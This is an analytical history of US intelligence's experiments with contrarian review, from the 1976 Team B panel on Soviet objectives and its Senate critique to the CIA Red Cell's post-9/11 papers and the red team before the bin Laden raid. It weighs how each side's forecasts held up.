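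Pipes got the job after two other candidates fell through. He took two generals, John Vogt and Jasper Welch, from a list the CIA gave him and proposed the other members himself. These included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; William Van Cleave, a strategist who had served on the SALT delegation; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) described the members as "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus.

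Team B's task was also one-sided, since it was to find out whether the data could support a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their full library of documents was not due until five days later. Pipes afterwards denied that his panel had reached its conclusions before examining the evidence, and dated its first meeting to 25 August. The minutes weaken that denial, although members such as Graham already knew the subject from their official work.

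The panel mainly accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would in their place. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators supposed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The panel traced this error to a preference for "hard" data from satellites and intercepted signals, which showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why. It gave more weight to "soft" evidence, particularly Soviet military writings. It concluded from these writings that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and that they sought superiority in every branch of the armed forces. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983, and saw no sign that civilian economic needs were holding back the military programmes.

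Pipes's panel faced the estimators at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Stoertz let junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, open the argument. By Pipes's account, one of them froze with his mouth open when a panel member questioned him. On 2 December both leaders briefed the advisory board, and Pipes was astonished to hear Team A present an estimate he thought agreed with his own on every essential point.

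Stoertz disputed this in a letter that *Commentary* printed after Pipes's article. He wrote that the estimates had expressed more concern each year because evidence of the Soviet build-up kept accumulating. He added that the drafters had accepted some valid points from all three panels but had not simply adopted their views. The finished estimate supports him on the last point. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes a three-way split in it. The main text stated that the Soviet Union was striving for the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war. The State Department doubted that Soviet leaders considered this a practical aim, while the military intelligence chiefs believed those leaders thought it attainable.

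### The leak of December 1976

The exercise was supposed to be secret, but the *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October, before the panels had finished. Few other outlets took notice until 26 December, when the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a new CIA estimate found the Soviet Union seeking superiority in arms. Jimmy Carter, who was about to become president, had promised to pursue a second SALT treaty and cut $5 billion from the defence budget. Many journalists and politicians concluded that someone was trying to limit what he could do. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, called the exercise an attempt to sabotage the treaty.

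The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks. Pipes gave the *Times* reporter an interview, but says he first confirmed that Bush and another senior CIA official had already spoken to the reporter. Members of the panel certainly wanted a wider audience. According to the CIA minutes, on 2 December they discussed declassifying the report or publishing articles on the same subject, and Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit them. This does not show that they leaked the report. The timing also counts against the idea that the exercise was designed to constrain Carter, since the board first proposed it more than a year before he was elected.

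### The Senate committee and its three dissenters

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It called outside review of the estimates legitimate and desirable, and praised the two technical panels for constructive discussions with the estimators that involved real give-and-take. It mainly criticised the objectives panel, saying that the panel's membership had "predetermined" the outcome and that it had spent much of its effort on old estimates instead of writing alternatives to parts of the current one, as it was supposed to. The committee also blamed the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. It recommended that future panels represent a broad range of expert opinion and work under closer supervision.

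Three senators added separate views. One of them, Gary Hart, thought the exercise was "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies already had the right to dissent in an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He believed the exercise had stifled more balanced views.

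Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with earlier estimates because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had misled their readers. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used strategists who had doubted the "missile gap", the large Soviet lead in missiles that US intelligence had wrongly predicted a few years before.

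Malcolm Wallop objected to the whole inquiry because the committee offered advice on improving the quality of estimates while expressly declining to judge whose were correct. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody could assess the competing arguments without asking which was true.

Pipes made much the same complaint in 1986, writing that politicians and reporters had asked about his panel's motives but never whether the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority. He also defended the panel's conduct, saying that CIA officials had told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate, and that nobody had limited the scope of the inquiry. He said he had examined past estimates because a single alternative paper would do no good if the CIA then returned to its old methods. The minutes give him some support, since they record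 him telling his colleagues in September that Robert Galvin, the board member overseeing the exercise, had approved this plan. Pipes also objected that a recently retired CIA employee had drafted the Senate report.

Team B still has admirers. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, reprinted excerpts from Team B's report and argued that the faults the report identified still affect US assessments. The excerpts omit the sentence saying that the panel's members were deliberately selected, but keep the next one, in which the panel says it tried to be objective.

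### How well each side forecast Soviet forces

The board was right that earlier estimates had been too low. Garthoff, who had worked on estimates at the CIA, compares the forecasts for intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers with the numbers later counted.

| Year of NIE | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
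| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even Air Force intelligence, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, predicted only 600–900 launchers for 1970. The estimators had assumed that Moscow would be satisfied with a force large enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why they expected the Soviet Union to settle for fewer ICBMs than the United States, which also wanted deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000.

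By 1976, however, this error was several years old. The first SALT agreement had fixed the number of launchers in 1972, and the debate was now about warheads, accuracy and intentions. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet documents made available in an American archive, which show a plan to have 6,200–6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and keep that number for the rest of the decade. US intelligence in 1974 had projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 by the mid-1980s. On this measure, the estimators were already overstating the Soviet threat when the board commissioned a panel to look for signs that it was larger than they thought.

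Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also predicted a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared, and worried that the Soviet Union would convert its mobile SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range, which it did not do. US intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by means other than sound, and the panel treated this lack of evidence as ominous. The Soviet economy was also more relevant than the panel thought. Moscow had just cut the rate of its military spending, and did not raise it again for nine years.

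Team B accused others of mirror-imaging, but one of its own members used an American comparison to classify the Soviet Backfire bomber. In September 1976 Vogt told his colleagues that the Backfire was clearly a strategic weapon, and likened it to the F-111, which some of the doubters counted as strategic. The CIA thought the Backfire was meant for targets in Europe and Asia, which is how the Soviet Union eventually used it.

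Garthoff concludes that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved to be wrong". That is fair to Team B's specific forecasts but too harsh on its criticism of method. In a draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), the intelligence community's own staff checked Team B's charges against estimates going back to 1960. They found that the panel had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view, and did not accept that the estimators had shaded their judgements to suit policy. But they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging on the central question of how many missiles Moscow would want, finding that analysts had neglected Soviet writings that would have made a larger force less surprising.

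### What Soviet leaders intended

In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a 1995 study, conducted for the Pentagon, that supports part of each side's case. Its interviewers spoke to former senior Soviet officers, military analysts and weapons specialists, who confirmed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, especially in the number of its ICBMs. They explained that they had feared an American first strike and wanted to be able to pre-empt one.

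Soviet leaders did not think they could win a nuclear war. A Soviet Defence Ministry study of 1968 had found that the country would lose even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted assurance that it was only an exercise. The interviews also suggest that much of the build-up came from an arms industry that delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Team B had attributed the scale of the build-up to the leadership's ambition and had not seriously considered that the arms industry might be driving it.

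Former officials have reasons to remember their intentions as defensive, but Podvig's documents support their account. The Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile missiles and on equipment that could still launch after an attack, both of which matter most to a country that expects its enemy to strike first. It also tested a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, but shelved the project in 1980, which it probably would not have done if it had been intent on destroying American missiles in their silos.

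Stoertz told Pipes that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. Pipes replied that Soviet writers had stopped boasting of victory largely because the publicity around Team B had shown their leaders how much harm the boasts did abroad. That is possible, but Pipes had counted the boasts as evidence for his view and would not let their disappearance weaken it.

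### The accuracy panel and the limits of good procedure

The technical panels have received much less attention, and Garthoff sets them aside. But the accuracy panel is a good test of the Senate committee's approach, because the committee praised its conduct and Soviet records now show the right answer.

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. In 1974 US intelligence judged that the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads would do no better than about 470 metres. Team B's accuracy panel believed that the missiles were more accurate and that Soviet instruments were better than the estimate allowed, although Roland Herbst, who spoke for the panel at a joint meeting in September 1976, acknowledged that there were no data on the quality of the guidance systems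 in two of the main missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The estimators resisted at first, but National Intelligence Estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres.

Podvig found Soviet figures of 650 to 700 metres for these missiles. He does not make the comparison himself, but his figures imply that the revision made the estimate worse, since the original was 180 to 230 metres too low and the revised one 250 to 300. Some uncertainty remains because Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error", which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the Western measure. The revised estimate of 400 metres would be the better one only if the true figure were below 435, but it is unlikely that his divisor was so far off, as he would have needed to divide by about 3.4.

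The panel's role in causing the revision is less certain. Garthoff attributes the later changes in estimates of Soviet weapons to new evidence, not to Team B's arguments. Even if he is right, the panel was arguing for a change in the wrong direction.

A difference of 70 metres mattered little on its own. But in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the missiles, and US analysts apparently mistook them for the more accurate generation they had expected in the 1980s. They estimated the new versions' accuracy at 220–280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350–400. By 1981 an NIE held that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos housing Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, so the "window of vulnerability" that dominated American defence debates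 around 1980 had not existed.

The Senate committee approved of the accuracy panel because specialists had argued with specialists and both sides had listened. Such an exchange helps when one side has information or reasoning that the other lacks, but neither side had the guidance data, so a polite discussion could do little more than spread the panel's belief. The committee rightly criticised the objectives panel for its membership, yet the agencies' own staff largely accepted that panel's complaint about mirror-imaging. The case shows that a reviewer cannot infer the quality of a dissent from how the dissenters behaved, although one case does not show that fair procedure makes estimates worse.

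Wallop was therefore right in principle, but in 1978 he had no reliable way to apply his test. He took the size of the Soviet build-up as proof that Team B had understood the Soviets' purpose, and the documents that contradict this emerged only decades later. The committee could, however, observe procedure. It could also have asked the panels for more forecasts like the one about the Backfire, which anyone with access to the intelligence could check in 1984.

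Moynihan's case for appointing sceptics works when a government knows which way its estimates are wrong. In 1976 the board judged this from errors made in the 1960s, and nobody asked a panel to consider whether the current estimates were too high. Such a panel might have noticed that the 470-metre estimate already overstated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles.

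## The CIA Red Cell and the proposal that preceded it

Outsiders pressed the Team B exercise on the intelligence agencies. The agencies had already spent more than a year considering whether to appoint their own critics, but they let the idea drop before anyone asked President Ford for a competitive analysis.

### Colby's plan for an automatic challenge

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. American analysts had also failed to predict the war. On the day it began, the CIA's daily bulletin judged that neither side seemed intent on starting one. Colby told Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". An internal summary that November said that everyone wanted this but predicted that they would disagree over the details.

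General Daniel Graham, who later sat on Team B, was then Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community. In January 1974 he had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. His staff tried the role twice more that year, once against a paper on Soviet détente policy. Graham thought it would be most useful for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. These could include an annex with an artificial dissent, clearly labelled as such.

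A full staff study followed in November 1974. It was based mainly on interviews with past and present managers of analysis, because no scheme could work without them. Most of them opposed a permanent challenger. Some said that role-playing pushes an advocate towards ever more extreme positions, since he and everyone else know he is acting. Others pointed out that many papers had to reach the White House too quickly for another round of argument. One national intelligence officer, a senior official responsible for estimates in a particular field, asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with an artificial dissent, since the agencies could hardly tell him to worry about a view they had no grounds for thinking correct.

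George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, set out his own objection in a February 1975 memorandum called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are, and that creating an office on that assumption shows little confidence in the analysts. This is a strong argument against an advocate who must always oppose the majority, but it is weaker against a reviewer who is free to agree. Carver accepted that papers needed special care when nearly everyone agreed or when a mistake could be disastrous.

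Richard Shryock, whose division had produced the study, gave the best answer to these objections. He thought the challenger's main purpose was to help analysts notice what they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, not to send dissents to policymakers. This largely answers the question of what a policymaker should do with the dissent, because he need not see it. Shryock wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions, did not have to respect a consensus among colleagues and did not read all of the day's intelligence. Such a person would know less than the analysts, but Shryock believed the challenge was valuable because it came from a different perspective. He did not explain how a manager could tell a fresh perspective from ignorance.

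The study also found that the options most acceptable to managers were the least likely to have any effect. General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. He proposed appointing a devil's advocate case by case, for papers that were unusually important, made clearly controversial judgements or could do serious harm if wrong. A senior officer would fill the role from the first draft to the last and, where a mistake would do the most harm, report in writing to Colby or to the board of agency chiefs.

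No record shows that Colby accepted or rejected this plan, but smaller experiments continued. In 1977 the CIA created a Senior Review Panel, which originally had three experts, to criticise important papers and act partly as a devil's advocate. Five years later the panel was still recommending a trial of the technique on one or two subjects.

### Tenet's order and the unit's brief

According to the blog Isegoria, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, called two senior colleagues to his office around midnight on 12 September 2001. He wanted a group that would "tell me things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, who helped to run the CIA's analytic directorate, set up the Red Cell with two senior analysts the next morning. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* dates the founding to 13 September and other accounts date it to the 12th, probably because the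 meeting took place around midnight.

The Red Cell's early members included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer, whose usual job was to recruit and run agents. None was a terrorism expert and only one specialised in the Middle East. This lack of specialists was deliberate, and close to what Shryock had wanted. Miscik was looking for people who could take existing reporting and "put it back together in different ways". They also had time to do so. A later review by the CIA's inspector general found that the main group of analysts in the Counterterrorism Center had produced one piece of alternative analysis before the attacks, and the analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury" of doing more.

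A box on the front of each Red Cell paper stated that it was meant "to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". The same box described the unit's remit as "the full range of relevant analytic issues", and its work soon spread beyond terrorism. By 8 October 2002 it was writing about how to govern Iraq after Saddam Hussein, in the CIA's *Occupied Iraq* (2002). The unit's report of 1 October 2002 is number 85 in its series (CIA, 2002), and its report of 13 March 2003, on exploiting a possible exile of Saddam, is number 107. If the numbering started at one, the Red Cell produced a report every four or five days in its first year and about one a week that winter. It also produced unnumbered special memoranda.

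The unit's name is easily confused with red team analysis, but imitating an adversary was only part of its work. Some early papers did this, including "The View from Usama's Cave", which imagined Osama bin Laden's thoughts. Richard Haass, who was at the State Department at the time, recalled the unit in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* as a group of analysts who dreamed up ways the enemy could cause major problems. But a Red Cell author could also write about allied voters, a historical parallel or American policy, and did not have to take anyone's side.

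Paul Frandano, one of the unit's first directors, said that Tenet had told it to annoy senior analysts, and it did. Some resented criticism from people who knew less than they did, and others later admitted that they had envied the unit's freedom. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early team was too male and too white, and so lacked perspectives from the developing world. Philip Mudd, then a senior manager in the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the papers but always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?", almost the same question that the intelligence officer who opposed a devil's advocate had asked in 1974.

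### The papers on Saddam Hussein's exile

The CIA has declassified several Red Cell papers from the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. By then Saudi Arabia had offered Saddam exile, and President Bush had indicated that he would accept this if the next government disarmed.

*Anticipating Saddam's Last-Gasp*, a CIA Red Cell paper dated 10 March 2003, answered a request to speculate about how Saddam might delay an attack. It suggested that he could accept exile and then drag out talks over the terms, resign in favour of someone he controlled, or stage a coup against himself and have one of his doubles "executed". He could also hand over weapons, let scientists travel abroad for interviews, invite American inspectors or agree to elections. The Red Cell treated all of these as tricks, partly because it had been asked only about ways to stall. But a government with nothing left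 to hide might have done several of them in earnest, and a reader who accepted the paper had a reason to dismiss almost any Iraqi concession in advance.

The CIA's *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* followed on 18 March 2003, the day after Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave. The paper called acceptance unlikely, without giving a probability, and argued that a departure could create nearly as many problems as a refusal. Saddam might send a double and stay behind. If he did leave, other governments would lose interest in disarming Iraq, the country might split into Kurdish, Sunni and Shia regions, and his successor might become "a new Saddam". The paper recommended making the offer without negotiation, with a plane waiting, and then sending a force that included American and British troops to occupy key points rapidly, so soldiers would have entered Iraq even if Saddam had complied.

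Both papers assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. So did the CIA memorandum *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (22 January 2003), which said Saddam had "a limited but real capability" to strike his neighbours with chemical and biological weapons. The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies issued their mistaken estimate of October 2002, and it was free to question the judgements on chemical and biological weapons. In these papers it was imaginative about other matters but did not question the most important assumption, that the weapons existed. Most of its reports from the period remain secret, however, and it may have questioned that assumption in one of them.

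The unit did better on the end of the war. The CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a report of 15 February, warned that great powers are often unprepared when fighting stops suddenly. It advised letting ordinary Iraqi soldiers surrender with dignity, which might prevent lasting resentment and help a new government recruit them. It suggested aiming the harshest terms at organisations such as the intelligence service and the Special Republican Guard. That May the American-led occupation dissolved the entire Iraqi army, a decision that many officers and historians blame for feeding the insurgency. The report gave good advice, but there is no public sign that it reached the people who made that decision.

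### The leaked papers of 2010

WikiLeaks published two later Red Cell papers in 2010. The box on the front now named the head of the CIA's analysts as the unit's patron, rather than the head of all US intelligence.

The CIA Red Cell's *Afghanistan*, dated 11 March 2010, appeared shortly after the Dutch government fell over its troop commitment to the NATO force. The Red Cell challenged the belief that French and German voters would go on ignoring the war. About 80 per cent of those polled in both countries opposed sending more troops, but at most 1.3 per cent named Afghanistan as their country's most urgent problem. The Red Cell argued that a summer of heavy casualties could turn this indifference into active opposition. To prevent that, it proposed messages that appealed to French concern for refugees and girls' schooling and to German fears of terrorism and opium.

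The paper assumed that the mission should continue and treated opposition as a communication problem, without considering whether the voters had a point. Its evidence that persuasion would work was also thin. Support for larger deployments rose from 4 to 15 per cent among French respondents, and from 7 to 13 per cent among Germans, when pollsters mentioned that President Obama had asked for them. The paper acknowledged that these numbers were small. It also noted that people who thought Afghans opposed the NATO force were less likely to support it, but this does not establish that correcting the belief would change their minds. WikiLeaks called the paper a recipe for manipulating public opinion in two allied countries. That description is accurate, but the paper's publication did not reveal whether anyone acted on it.

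The CIA Red Cell's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an "Exporter of Terrorism"?* (5 February 2010) collected examples of Americans who had supported or committed terrorism abroad, at a time when American officials were worried about terrorists entering the country. David Headley had scouted targets for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which killed more than 160 people. Baruch Goldstein, a doctor from New York, had murdered 29 Palestinians in Hebron in 1994, and Irish-Americans had helped finance the IRA.

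The paper then argued that if foreign governments came to see the United States this way, they might demand information about American suspects, refuse to hand over their own, or even abduct people from American soil. It gave no estimate of how likely this was and no evidence that any government already held such a view. The Tradecraft Primer's "What If?" technique would have required an explanation of how such a view might take hold.

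The Los Angeles Times' *'Secret' CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared the Red Cell paper to the musings of a think tank and summed up its conclusion as "It would not be a good thing." The Register's *Wikileaks publishes secret CIA memo* (2010) reported the CIA's reply that Red Cell papers were meant to provoke thought. That defence is reasonable, since a point that seems obvious in a newspaper may still be new to an office absorbed in protecting the United States. But it also makes the work very hard to judge, because almost any paper will provoke some thought in somebody.

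### The red team on bin Laden's compound

In the spring of 2011 American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) collects several estimates of the probability that he was, taken from published accounts, chiefly of a meeting with Obama that March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death* gives another estimate, from Leon Panetta, the CIA's director. Emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) gives one from Michael Leiter of the National Counterterrorism Center, quoting Bob Woodward's reporting.

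| Who | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95 per cent |
| Most of those at the March meeting | About 80 per cent |
| Leon Panetta | 60–80 per cent |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60 per cent |
| President Obama's own conclusion | About 50 per cent |
| Michael Leiter | About 40 per cent |
| Lowest estimates at the March meeting | 30–40 per cent |

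Shortly before the raid on bin Laden's compound, a separate group of terrorism experts reviewed the evidence that he was there. Officials called the group a red team, but it did not imitate al-Qaeda or write speculative papers as the Red Cell did. Its members could agree with the existing case, much as an Israeli officer can in a shadow assessment. The Associated Press (2011) reported that they were more doubtful than the original analysts, mainly because they did not believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. Obama approved the raid anyway, and US forces found bin Laden there.

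So the review moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero. Because bin Laden was there, 95 per cent scores 0.0025, 80 per cent 0.04 and 40 per cent 0.36. But one cannot tell from a single event who judges evidence well, because events that a good forecaster rates at 40 per cent should still happen two times in five. A better criticism is that the team's reasoning relied on an assumption about how a careful fugitive behaves, which may have been as much of a mind-set as anything in the original case.

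Obama complained that the range of figures gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the range need not have confused him. Someone who finds 40 and 80 per cent equally plausible should act on their average, 60 per cent. On that reasoning, Obama's 50 per cent would mean giving the 40 per cent estimate three times the weight of the 80 per cent one, since 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. He may not have reached his figure that way, and Leiter's 40 per cent was not necessarily the red team's. Still, the method lets a policymaker take account of a dissent, provided that the dissenters state a probability they believe.

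The numbers probably did not decide the matter. William McRaven, the admiral who planned the raid, said in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that his tactical plan would have been much the same whether bin Laden was there or not. The planners kept almost nothing on paper. McRaven and a White House colleague, Nicholas Rasmussen, warned that recollections like theirs might blur details and the order of events, a caution that also applies to accounts of who doubted what and when.

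### Alternative analysis as a duty

While the Red Cell was becoming established, Congress and two commissions tried to extend the practice of dissent to every agency. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that the government had to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". That year's intelligence reform act required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conducted alternative analysis "as appropriate".

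In March 2005 the presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons went further and called for a formal system of competitive and even explicitly contrarian analysis, by groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups must not merely take a harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B. This was a sound warning, because a contrarian view of Iraq in 2002 would have been less alarming than the prevailing one.

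The 2007 analytic standards required structured techniques "to the extent possible" and alternative analysis "where appropriate". These qualifications made the standards tolerable for people with deadlines, but they also let the analysts whose assumptions most needed testing decide whether to test them.

### Separate units or better habits

Micah Zenko, who wrote the book *Red Team* (2015) while at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours separate groups. In a Council interview, also titled *Red Team*, he described military headquarters where staff work together for up to 20 hours a day towards a single objective. Staff who challenge the plan there are challenging the colleagues they sit beside, so the commander may need outsiders to do it. Cancian (2017), a former Marine captain, praised the book's case for cells of independent critics in a review that was also titled *Red Team*. Zenko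 acknowledges that such groups cost money and can damage morale.

In 2004, Warren Fishbein, of the CIA's school for analysts, and Gregory Treverton, of RAND, argued that the older techniques suited fairly stable questions, such as the size of a country's missile force, on which analysts hold a settled judgement that someone can challenge. They thought terrorist networks changed too quickly for that, and that an occasional exercise would soon be out of date. They wanted analysts instead to look for anomalies and revise their explanations continually, a habit they took from research on organisations such as aircraft carriers, where small errors can kill people. Several of the managers who opposed Colby's plan had also said that criticism belonged in the daily work of drafting.

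The Counterterrorism Center's record before September 2001 is a problem for this view, because its analysts had no time to consider alternatives and urging them to adopt better habits would not have given them more. The Red Cell's Iraq papers weaken Zenko's view, since the unit's members were free of the hierarchy and the deadlines but still worked from the same assumption about weapons as everyone else. The two approaches are compatible, and the simplest way to combine them would be for regular analysts to list the assumptions they have stopped questioning and for the separate unit to choose its subjects from that list.

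Very little is known about whether the Red Cell has changed anyone's mind. Someone valued it enough to request the memorandum of 10 March 2003, and former officials remember its papers. But no public record links a Red Cell paper to a change in a National Intelligence Estimate or to a presidential decision, and the CIA has released no assessment of how the Red Cell's speculations turned out.

The unit was still operating in 2021, twenty years after Tenet created it, and by then covered most regions and subjects. Analysts from other agencies had served tours in it. No public account found from 2025 or 2026 shows whether it still exists, how many people it employs or who reads its papers.
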